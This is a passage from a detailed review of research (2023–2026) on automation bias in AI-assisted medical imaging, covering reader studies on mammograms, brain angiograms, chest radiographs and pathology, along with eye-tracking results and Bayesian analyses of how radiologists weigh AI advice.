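In an editorial that accompanied the paper, Pascal Baltzer, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, urged caution in using AI for breast imaging without proper training and knowledge of its reliability. He recommended continuous training for radiologists, regular performance measurement with feedback, and transparent, validated algorithms. He also suggested running the AI in the background as a triage system, which, according to *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings*, would offer a result only when it was likely to help.

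The Cologne experiment tested none of these ideas. Earlier work gives some support to training, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors among Skitka's students. Regular feedback would address a problem that Dratsch's readers faced, because radiologists who never learn which suggestions were wrong have little chance of noticing that the AI has become less reliable.

Baltzer's triage proposal would leave readers with fewer suggestions to copy. But a reader who knows that the AI shows a suggestion only when it would be useful may take a missing suggestion as a sign that the mammogram is normal, as readers did when CAD placed no prompts.

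## 2023 to 2026: how far experience protects, and when radiologists trust AI too little

In the Cologne study, the most experienced readers were the least swayed by wrong AI categories, but without an unaided baseline it was impossible to tell whether they were resisting the AI or were simply more skilled. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich recorded such a baseline for brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They also used a commercial product, mdbrain, so the wrong suggestions were errors the software actually made.

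### False alarms on brain angiograms

Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst and bleed, on 20 MR angiograms (MRI scans that show the arteries). The software had marked at least one harmless vessel, usually a loop or a funnel-shaped branch, on ten of the scans and only real aneurysms on the other ten. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. When they used the software, they saw its marks first, and the team had shown them five correct marks beforehand to build trust. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 ("certainly not present") to 4 ("certainly present").

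The table gives the results for the falsely marked vessels, with 30 readings per group, and then for all the scans.

| | 3 residents (under a year of neuroradiology) | 3 board-certified radiologists (2 to 3 years) | 3 neuroradiologists (4 to 14 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly not present", without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Rated "certainly not present", with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
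| Recommended follow-up, without AI | 10 readings | 11 readings | 11 readings |
| Recommended follow-up, with AI | 22 readings | 12 readings | 9 readings |
| Aneurysms found, without and with AI | 69%, 100% | 97%, 97% | 94%, 97% |

When reading without AI, the residents were as sure as the neuroradiologists that these vessels were harmless, so a lack of skill in judging them can't explain why the residents deferred to the AI.

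The residents did have a reason to trust the software. Without it they found about 25 of 36 aneurysms (12 aneurysms, three readers), and with it they found all 36, but they also recommended follow-up for 12 more harmless vessels. The balance would be much worse in practice, where aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one and that software of this kind raises a false alarm on about 16% of scans. If the residents behaved the same way on 1,000 such scans, they would find roughly six more aneurysms and recommend about 65 more needless follow-ups. But they might learn to dismiss the software's false alarms, which would make up about nine in ten flagged scans under these assumptions, compared with half in the experiment.

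The result for the neuroradiologists is encouraging, but it comes from three people. If the marks had lowered their "certainly not present" ratings by ten points, that would be a difference of only three readings, which chance could easily hide. The middle group's fall of 13 points was not significant either (p = 0.18).

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, as the CAD experiments did with unmarked cancers. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, and worried little about misses. All three groups also read faster with the software; the neuroradiologists took 118 seconds per scan instead of 154. A reader who trusts the software to find everything and spends less time on the scan seems likely to make omission errors.

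Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Experts who resist a false mark in an experiment may therefore still act on one in a hospital.

### Radiographers and pathologists

Two experiments outside radiologists' own work also found that experience helped. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones online. Each participant decided whether three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from 21, showed anything wrong. They answered first without AI, then after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence. The AI was a real system, but it got only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

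When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups gained about the same amount (13.0 and 14.7 points). Taken at face value, these results mean the radiographers used good advice as readily as the students and gave way to bad advice half as often. Students also reported changing their minds more often after the AI's verdict, 32.7% of the time against 19.3%.

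But the radiographers gave only 39 answers after a wrong verdict, so their 4.3-point loss amounts to about two answers. The task was also very different from clinical work. Over 40% of the participants used a mobile phone, and accuracy without AI was 52% on a yes-or-no question, barely above chance.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic tests. The experts judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week washout period, judged them again with estimates from a working AI. In each session, they judged half of the images under time pressure. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

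Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one common genetic test requires at least 25%. Average performance improved with the AI, but in about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate.

That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave way when the AI was wrong and they had been right alone. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for a fifth of the images, and the experts alone were right on three quarters of those. Only 15% of assessments would then have been at risk, and nearly half of those would have changed from right to wrong. But some of these changes had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who estimates 27% one day and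 23% two weeks later has crossed the 25% threshold without seeing any AI suggestion, and the experts always did the unaided session first.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but wrong answers given under time pressure were further from the truth. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more years in the profession or had been more confident when working alone, but more if they felt more confident during the AI-assisted session.

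### Who decides that the AI was wrong

In each of these experiments, someone had to decide the right answer before a suggestion could be counted as wrong. For the Munich scans, two senior neuroradiologists decided it by agreement. A catheter angiogram, the more reliable test, was available for only one patient in 20.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much this choice can matter. Their 51 participants were high-school students without medical training, so the experiment does not show how far experts defer to AI. The students looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI, in two sessions 28 days apart. The researchers chose the images so that the AI matched the collection's public labels on 35 of the 50.

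Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI (p = 0.002). The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images again, and this panel judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

The students' apparent reliance on the AI also fell, although their answers were the same. They agreed with a wrong AI in 15.6% of cases according to the public labels, but in 7.8% according to the panel. Slightly more than half of the drop came from removing the uncertain images, and the rest from changing labels. Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was closer to the truth, since its members often disagreed with one another. Neither percentage measures blind deference, because a student who agreed with a wrong AI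 may already have held the same opinion.

This raises doubt about whether experience protects radiologists. When senior specialists decide which marks are false, readers with the same training are likely to agree with them, so they will look resistant to the AI partly for that reason. In Munich, the most senior of the nine readers agreed completely with the two specialists when reading without AI. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the specialists were right, but it would also happen if all three shared the same habits.

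### Years of experience do not predict who gains

A much larger analysis found no sign that experience determines who benefits from AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 140 radiologists judged chest radiographs with and without AI. The AI gave a probability for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and the radiologists gave their own. The researchers measured how many points the radiologists' probabilities were from the average opinion of an expert panel.

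AI reduced the errors of some radiologists and increased those of others. The team tested whether having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, or having used AI tools before predicted who would gain from AI. None of the three did, alone or together. When a model combined all three, the radiologists it predicted would gain more improved by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, and the rest improved by 0.09.

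Radiologists' accuracy without AI did not predict how much it helped them either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, and found no significant link between them. To show why the separate sets matter, they also measured both on the same patients. Weaker radiologists then seemed to gain significantly more, but only because of regression to the mean. This effect also makes it hard to interpret the losses of the six best readers in the UK trial of CAD.

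These results are more consistent with the Munich ones than they seem. Yu's team measured the total effect of AI over all cases, so a resident who finds more aneurysms but orders more needless scans could show no net change. The 140 participants were also working radiologists, half of them with more than six years of experience, whereas the large effect in Munich appeared only in people in their first year of neuroradiology. Gaube's experiment with chest radiographs also did not find that years of experience predicted who followed wrong advice. Experience may matter a lot in the first year or two of a specialty and much less after that.

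The size of the AI's error did predict the harm. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. In the only 371 of more than 176,000 readings where it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. For AI errors of the same size, the radiologists did worse when the AI's probability was too high than when it was too low. Yu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about psychology from this, because the AI's probability can be correlated with the right answer, with the radiologists' own estimates and with how they use the AI.

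### What a reader should do with the AI's answer

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging whether a radiologist relies on AI too much or too little. She converts her own estimate of the probability of disease to odds, then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's result, which is how common that result is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it.

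Suppose a radiologist has studied an image and thinks there is a 30% chance of disease. The odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The AI then calls the image negative, as it does for 80% of healthy patients and 16% of diseased ones. The likelihood ratio is 16/80, or 1/5, so the odds fall to 0.086, a probability of about 8%.

As with a missing CAD prompt, this is correct only if the AI's evidence is independent of her own, and the AI may also miss a shadow faint enough to leave her undecided. She needs to know the AI's record on patients who look to her like this one. It might call 80% of the healthy ones negative, but also 40% of the diseased ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2, the odds of disease fall to 0.21, and the probability falls to about 18%. If she follows up every patient above 10%, for example, whether she follows up this one depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers.

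In practice she can't look up that second ratio. Manufacturers publish sensitivity and specificity for all patients together, and using those figures would give her the 8%.

### A system more accurate than most of the radiologists

Economists at MIT and their colleagues used this standard to test real radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) reports an expanded version of the experiment that Yu's team had analysed, with 227 radiologists, so the two papers share most of their participants. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019. The researchers told the radiologists how it worked and how accurate it was, and showed them 50 examples of its output. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without AI. Every radiologist had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, for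 half of the readings.

The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for correct answers, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Access to its predictions did not make the participants more accurate on average, even though the probabilities they gave ended up about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history improved their accuracy by 4%.

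The average hid gains and losses. AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and it helped radiologists who had been unsure. It did harm when its own prediction was uncertain, and it did harm to radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. Extra information should never make a person who follows Bayes' rule less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. The researchers described how with a weighted version of the rule:

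log(odds after AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds before AI)

This is Bayes' rule when b and d both equal 1 and the ratio allows for overlap. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it used the ratio that ignores overlap. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would get under Bayes' rule, and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

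Applied to the patient with a 30% chance of disease, these figures give the following results.

| How the radiologist combines the evidence | Chance of disease |
|---|---|
| Her own view only | 30% |
| Full weight on the AI, ignoring overlap (ratio 1/5) | 8% |
| Full weight on the AI, allowing for overlap (ratio 1/2) | 18% |
| The estimated weights, ignoring overlap | 24% |

The typical radiologist would thus move too little here, even though ignoring the overlap pushes her towards moving too far.

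Agarwal and colleagues call the first error "automation neglect" and reserve "automation bias" for people who weigh the AI's evidence more heavily than their own. By that definition, a radiologist can follow several wrong suggestions and still count as neglecting the AI. The radiologists' weight of 0.26 can't be compared directly with the near-equal weight that the pathologists gave the AI, because the pathologists' figure describes how people average two estimates, while the radiologists' figure describes how strongly they respond to evidence.

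As in the other experiments, the finding depends on the expert panel, but it held under several changes to the standard, including leaving out patients on whom the panel was divided. It also depends on the assumption that the probabilities a radiologist reported without AI reflect everything she knew that overlapped with the AI's evidence. The weights are averages, and individual radiologists varied. 48% of them improved with AI.

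The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly, hospitals would do better to give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. They take agreement with five specialists as the goal, and their advice concerns two findings on one kind of image.

### How radiologists can trust AI too little and still follow it into mistakes

The experiments with planted errors seem to contradict this, because Bernstein's radiologists reversed most of their right answers on healthy patients whom the sham AI had called abnormal. But that figure covers only the cases where the AI was wrong, and on those cases giving the AI any weight tends to lower accuracy. If the AI's evidence about the patient in the example really is independent, a radiologist who follows Bayes' rule exactly will lower her estimate to 8% and may send the patient home. About eight of every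 100 such patients will have the disease, and she would have followed up all eight without the AI. A researcher who looked only at those eight would record blind deference every time, even though the radiologist was using the AI correctly.

Small shifts can also change decisions. Suppose 10% of patients have some finding, a radiologist's own estimate for one patient is also 10%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, she takes it as a sign of disease. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 17%, much less than halfway to the AI's estimate. If she orders a CT scan for anyone above 15%, she now orders an unneeded one. Wrong advice can most easily turn a right decision into a wrong one on borderline images like this.

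Overlap explains why such a shift can be a mistake even when the AI's figure is reasonable. The AI may have given 30% because of a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and recognised as a rib, in which case its answer should not change her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues saw this pattern when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. The radiologists raised their own probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered them on average. Giving the AI too little weight does not prevent this error, but it does make the shift smaller.

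A single average weight may also be the wrong way to describe how people use AI advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied people who receive advice without knowing how the adviser produces it (the "DGP", or data-generating process). They asked 377 Americans to estimate from photographs the probability that strangers were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people hardly changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a confident opinion. They changed them most when it contradicted a confident opinion, and less when they had been unsure. A model like the one fitted to the radiologists instead predicts the largest changes among unsure people, and two other models predicted the answers better.

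If radiologists behave the same way, the AI would most influence a reader who is confident and right when its suggestion contradicts her judgment. Some evidence from radiology fits this. In Munich, most of the ratings that rose with the software had started at "certainly not present", and Agarwal's radiologists lost accuracy on patients they had confidently judged free of disease. However, a rating at the bottom of the scale can only go up, so part of that pattern would appear whatever the readers were thinking. The people judging photographs were also not experts, and the share of "certainly not present" ratings did not change among the three neuroradiologists in Munich.

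## 2025 and 2026: eye tracking and new tests with mammogram readers

The City University researchers recorded only decisions, so they could not tell whether readers had overlooked the unmarked cancers or seen and dismissed them. In 2025 and 2026, three teams recorded readers' eye movements with and without software marks, and a team in Milan repeated the test with wrong BI-RADS categories, this time including unaided readings.

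### What an eye tracker records

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a typical eye tracker, a small camera in front of the screen with two infrared lights. The lights illuminate the reader's eyes, the camera picks up the reflections, and a computer calculates where on the screen the reader is looking. Eyes move in jumps, with brief rests between them called fixations. Researchers count and time the fixations and map where they fall.

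The first such study in medical imaging dates from 1963. It found that each person searches in their own way and covers the image unevenly, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. Later studies usually measure how soon the eyes reach the abnormality, how long they stay on it, and how long the reader spends on the whole image. Some also measure coverage, the share of the breast or lungs that the reader looks at.

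Researchers use these measures to separate search errors, in which the eyes never land on the abnormality, from decision errors, in which they land on it but the reader doesn't recognise it. They usually tell the two apart by how long the reader looked at the spot. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) classed a liver tumour as prone to search errors if most of the radiologists who missed it had looked at it for less than two seconds, and as prone to decision errors if most had looked for longer. At a lower radiation dose, which makes CT images noisier, radiologists missed more of the tumours prone to search errors but missed those prone to decision errors about as often as before (10% against 7.6%, a difference within chance). A change in reading conditions can therefore cause one kind of error without the other.

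The table shows what one would expect to see if a missing mark caused either kind of error.

| Measure | If readers search less | If readers see the cancer and dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the cancer | Often close to zero | Often two seconds or more |
| Coverage of the breast | Falls | Need not change |
| Fixations per second, and their length | May fall | Need not change |
| Total reading time | Falls | May hardly change |

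Only the time spent looking at the cancer itself tests the two explanations directly. A long look doesn't mean that a radiologist detected the cancer, because radiologists look longer at places where they miss an abnormality than at places where they detect one, according to a study cited in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*.

### Less of the breast and more time on the lesion

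Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tested 12 breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions, with four to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without the commercial product Transpara, which scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI | p |
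|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Coverage of the breast | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the eyes reached the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

With AI, the radiologists covered about a seventh less of the breast and looked at the lesion for a second longer. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI is right. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, notes that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it. But because the AI was usually right in this study, we can learn little from the averages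 about cancers that it missed, some of which may lie in the part of the breast that readers no longer look at.

The marks did not lead the radiologists to look at the lesion any sooner. The researchers' explanation, reported by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, is that the product first showed a risk category for the whole examination and displayed its marks only when the radiologist clicked a button. Until then, the radiologists probably searched as usual.

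In a pilot study with chest radiographs, coverage changed in the opposite direction. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists to read 180 images with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. On the 96 images where a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer when the box was shown. Coverage of the lungs was 10.5 percentage points higher with boxes. But the session with boxes always came first, so coverage may have been lower without them because the radiologists were seeing the images for the second time.

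Another 24 images had no box on the nodule, though half of them had a wrong box elsewhere. The published rates imply that one radiologist found 16 of these 24 nodules without the boxes and only two with them. The other two radiologists found slightly more with the boxes (17 versus 14, and 13 versus 11). The first radiologist followed the display almost completely, so an average over the three would wrongly suggest a moderate effect on everyone.

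That radiologist's misses more likely came from deferring to the AI when deciding than from a hurried search. The radiologist was also the fastest and covered the least of the lungs, but covered even less without the boxes (47%, against 53% with them) and still found most of the nodules. However, the coverage figures come from the images with correct boxes, and the radiologist may have searched less when no box appeared.

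### Ten NHS readers and the errors of a real product

The most direct test of experienced readers was a University of Nottingham pilot study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), published in *Radiology* in July. Its 10 readers came from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years of experience. They read 60 cases without AI while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with Lunit software that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

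The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy women. These were natural errors, though far more frequent than in practice.

| | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Median specificity, 14 healthy women the AI marked | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |
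| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Length of a fixation, healthy women the AI marked | 0.56 s | 0.54 s | < 0.01 |

The p-value of 0.002 is the smallest that the researchers' statistical test can give for ten people. If they compared each reader's results with and without the AI, all ten must have found fewer of these cancers with it, so the loss does not come from one or two unusually trusting readers, as it would have in the chest radiograph experiment.

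AuntMinnie reports that readers using the AI took a median of 25 seconds to read a case with no marks and 34 seconds to read one with four or more. They probably spent the extra time checking the marks.

Sources disagree about which cases had shorter fixations. AuntMinnie attributes them to the cancers that the AI missed. In their abstract, the researchers attribute them to the healthy women whom the AI falsely marked, and in Hall's (2026) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* they describe a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. The researchers are the better source. They also report that gaze did not change when the AI was right.

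### Readers recalled fewer women of both kinds

When reading alone, the median reader recalled 10 of the 14 women whose cancers the AI missed, and five or six with the AI. Of the 14 healthy women with false AI marks, the median reader recalled 11 alone and eight or nine with the AI. Recalls fell in this group too, although a false mark, if it has any effect, should make a reader more likely to recall a woman.

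The order of the sessions is one possible cause. The unaided round always came first, so any tendency to recall fewer women the second time would look like an effect of the AI. Both Nottingham results point towards fewer recalls, so a general change in caution could have produced them. Bernstein's experiment used the same order, but false positives and false negatives both rose.

Among the falsely marked healthy women, the odds of recall fell by a factor of 2.4, from 11:3 to about 8.5:5.5. If the same factor applied to the women with cancer, their odds of recall would fall from 10:4 to just over 1:1, and sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. By this rough estimate, order alone could account for about 20 of the 32 points, and the missing marks for the other 12.

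The other possible cause is the scores. In the researchers' example of a false positive, the software put three marks on a woman's mammogram, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the 10 readers picked out something suspicious without the AI, and only two did so with it. The case counts as a false positive because the software showed marks, but a reader who was already worried about a spot could easily take 35 out of 100 as reassurance. A Swedish team using Lunit's software set the threshold for a positive result at 40, to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist, and by that standard the AI's result for this woman was a correct negative.

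If many of the marks had scores like these, both main results would have the same explanation. Low scores and missing marks would have made the readers less willing to recall women, which was good for the healthy women and bad for the ones with cancer. The higher specificity would then be another case of readers following the AI, and not, as Hall's article concludes, evidence that experts resist false alarms.

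The unaided readings also overstate how often these readers would recall women in a clinic. Without AI, they recalled 79% of the healthy women the AI had falsely marked and 71% of the women whose cancer it had missed, so their threshold for recall was very low. In ordinary screening, where almost every mammogram is normal, they would probably have missed some of the cancers they found without AI.

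The researchers name other limits: the study included few healthy women whose mammograms the software correctly left unmarked, it used only one company's software, and its readers had little experience with AI. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna wrote in an editorial that readers used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She thought the most reliable solution was for each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. In another editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston called for studies in different clinics as radiologists gain experience with these tools.

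### Can the eye movements explain the missed cancers?

The Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" and that the visual search itself narrowed.

The differences in eye movements are too small to explain the drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Over half a minute, 0.47 fixations per second comes to about 14 fixations, and 0.44 to about 13. If each fixation had the same chance of landing on the cancer, 6% fewer would lower sensitivity only to roughly 67%. On the same assumption, the larger change in Gommers' experiment, a seventh less coverage, would lower it to about 61%.

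The number of fixations per second may also fail to show a shorter search, because a reader who searches at her usual pace but stops after 15 seconds has a normal rate. Total reading time would show the shorter search, but the 25- and 34-second times come from different cases in the same round, and comparing them mixes the time saved on unmarked cases with the time spent checking marks.

The difference in fixation rate may also be due to chance. The researchers looked at two gaze measures for at least four kinds of case. If there were no real effect, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 22% of the time.

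Even if the difference is real, it may be a result of the decision rather than its cause. A reader who has decided that a mammogram is normal has less reason to go back over it, so she will make fewer fixations. An average over the whole image can't show whether she had already looked at the cancer. The data are consistent with a less careful search, but also with readers seeing something, finding no mark on it and dismissing it.

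### Which answers readers gave up

An earlier Swedish experiment offers more evidence for that explanation, although it did not track eye movements. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom developed cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the work of reading each case twice and discussing the ones that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and again at least six weeks later with Lunit's software. Two of the three co-wrote the paper, so they knew what it was about.

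The radiologists who had originally screened these women recalled 61% of those with cancer and 2% of those without. In the experiment, radiologists reading the same mammograms without AI recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the others. They lacked the earlier images that the original readers had, but the researchers think they recalled more women mainly because they gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set. With the AI, they recalled 75% of the women with cancer and 14% of the others, so the AI brought both rates closer to those of the original screening.

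Nearly all the changed answers went from positive to negative.

| | Reader one | Reader two |
|---|---|---|
| Positive answers that became negative with AI | 66 of 321 | 102 of 251 |
| Of these, women who had cancer | 25 | 32 |
| Negative answers that became positive with AI | 2 of 437 | 4 of 507 |

Ordinary inconsistency between two readings would change answers in both directions. The AI could find cancers that these readers had missed, but the prospect of a mark almost never led them to change a negative answer to a positive one. Negative AI results, however, led them to change between a fifth and two fifths of their positive answers.

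Of the 168 changes from positive to negative, 161 concerned mammograms that the reader had rated 3 out of 5, the middle category. Readers almost never changed a 4 or a 5 to negative. They were also more likely to dismiss faint signs, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue, than clusters of calcium specks. Readers seem to have seen a borderline feature and taken the AI's result as a reason to dismiss it. However, they had noticed the feature in the earlier session, and it is unclear whether they noticed it again. Their average time per case also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, which a shorter search or familiarity with the images could explain.

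About two thirds of the dropped answers were false alarms. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and 23 fewer women with cancer. This trade-off would look far better in ordinary screening, because nearly all the women screened are healthy.

### The Milan experiment

Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology published a reader study in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms, half from women with cancer. They read them first without AI, then with an AI that suggested a category similar to BI-RADS, and finally with the same AI and a heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart.

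The team secretly shifted the AI's category by one step on 60 mammograms, or 30% of the total. A shift that small is plausible, since radiologists often differ from one another by a single category. For half of the shifted cases, radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before answering, and the team counted how often they followed it. For the other half, radiologists answered first, and the team counted how often they abandoned a correct answer for the shifted one.

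The table shows the results in AuntMinnieEurope's report. The medium group's rates follow from the totals.

| | Suggestion shown before the answer | Suggestion shown after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium experience | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High experience | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six radiologists | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| All six, with heatmaps | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

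The first column probably includes some radiologists who would have chosen the shifted category anyway, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. The second column is stronger evidence because these radiologists had already given the right answer. Its rate is a share of all 180 readings, including any where the first answer was wrong, so the radiologists changed at least 33.9% of their right answers to wrong ones.

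Experience made a modest difference. The most experienced pair followed 18 of 60 shifted suggestions in the first column, and the least experienced pair followed 25. With two people in each group, one cautious radiologist could account for the gap. The gap is consistent with the Cologne result, in which experience reduced but did not eliminate the influence of wrong categories.

The heatmaps seem to have halved the errors, but the session with heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were seeing every mammogram for the third time. They may have recognised some of the images or become warier of the AI. The heatmaps may also have helped as intended, by showing that the AI's suggestion wasn't based on any particular part of the image.

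AuntMinnieEurope reports one rate, one in three, for all the shifts, whether they raised or lowered the category. This rate shows how easily a suggestion can move an answer by one step, but it is not a rate of missed cancers or needless biopsies, because only some of these shifts would change the patient's care. It also doesn't show whether experts are swayed more easily by reassuring suggestions or by warnings.

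### Why a missing mark may mislead experts more than a false one

Skill in recognising harmless features protects an experienced reader against false marks much more than against missing ones. She can recognise a falsely marked spot as harmless, but she can only check for a missing mark by searching the whole image as thoroughly as if there were no software.

She will also learn from experience with the software to trust an unmarked image. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a study of more than 30,000 mammographic examinations at the University of California, Los Angeles. When only the cases that a commercial AI rated as elevated risk were counted as flagged, its sensitivity was 74.4%, it flagged 14.0% of examinations, and 99.8% of the unflagged examinations were free of cancer. If five of 1,000 women have cancer, the AI would flag 140 women, about four of whom have cancer, and pass 860,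 about one of whom has cancer. A reader who follows up her cases will see dozens of false marks for every true one, and may work for weeks before she sees a cancer that the AI missed.

The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks, because 99.5% of the women were healthy. Like a missing CAD prompt, it is also weaker evidence about doubtful cases, the ones that readers in the Swedish experiment gave up.

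In an editorial on the Gommers study, Wolfe adds that readers miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. Cancer is rarer still among images the AI leaves unmarked, so a reader who knows this may search them the way people search for things they don't expect to find. This would cause search errors as well as decision errors.

Bernstein's experiment showed that false alarms can still mislead skilled people, though in most of its sessions with AI the radiologists had no marked spot to rule out. The evidence that missing marks are more dangerous than false alarms is strongest for experienced mammogram readers, who can inspect each marked spot and are used to dismissing most of them.

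Taib and colleagues recommend that companies set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may dismiss false marks, but without adding marks, since more marks slow reading. With a given product, these aims conflict. When the Los Angeles team also counted intermediate-risk cases as positive, sensitivity rose to 94.0%, but the share of examinations flagged rose to 41.8%, Imaging Technology News reports. Per 1,000 women, the AI would then miss about 0.3 cancers instead of 1.3 and flag 418 women instead of 140. Only about one in 2,000 unflagged mammograms would contain a cancer, so readers would have even less reason to doubt the AI when it missed one.

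## 2023 to 2026: attempts to make readers less deferential

Manufacturers can change their software's threshold to reduce missed cancers or extra marks, but not both, so researchers have also tried to change how readers use the advice. They have explained the AI's output, warned readers about its errors, asked readers to judge the image before seeing the advice, and flagged cases where the AI is unsure. Courts and legislators also influence readers and may be making them more deferential.

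A good remedy for automation bias has to make readers reject wrong advice while still accepting right advice. Making them disagree with the AI more often is not enough, because when an AI is usually right, most disagreement with it is mistaken.

### Explanations and warnings

If an AI shows which part of the breast led to its suggestion, the reader can inspect that part and reject the suggestion if the tissue looks normal. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tested this idea on 92 radiologists, a third from Europe and the rest from Iran, in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023). The team included Dratsch, who led the Cologne experiment.

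Each radiologist gave a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms and could click a button to see a suggestion they believed came from a real AI. The researchers had made 22 of the 30 suggestions correct and eight wrong. Four of the wrong suggestions were too high and four too low, mostly by one category.

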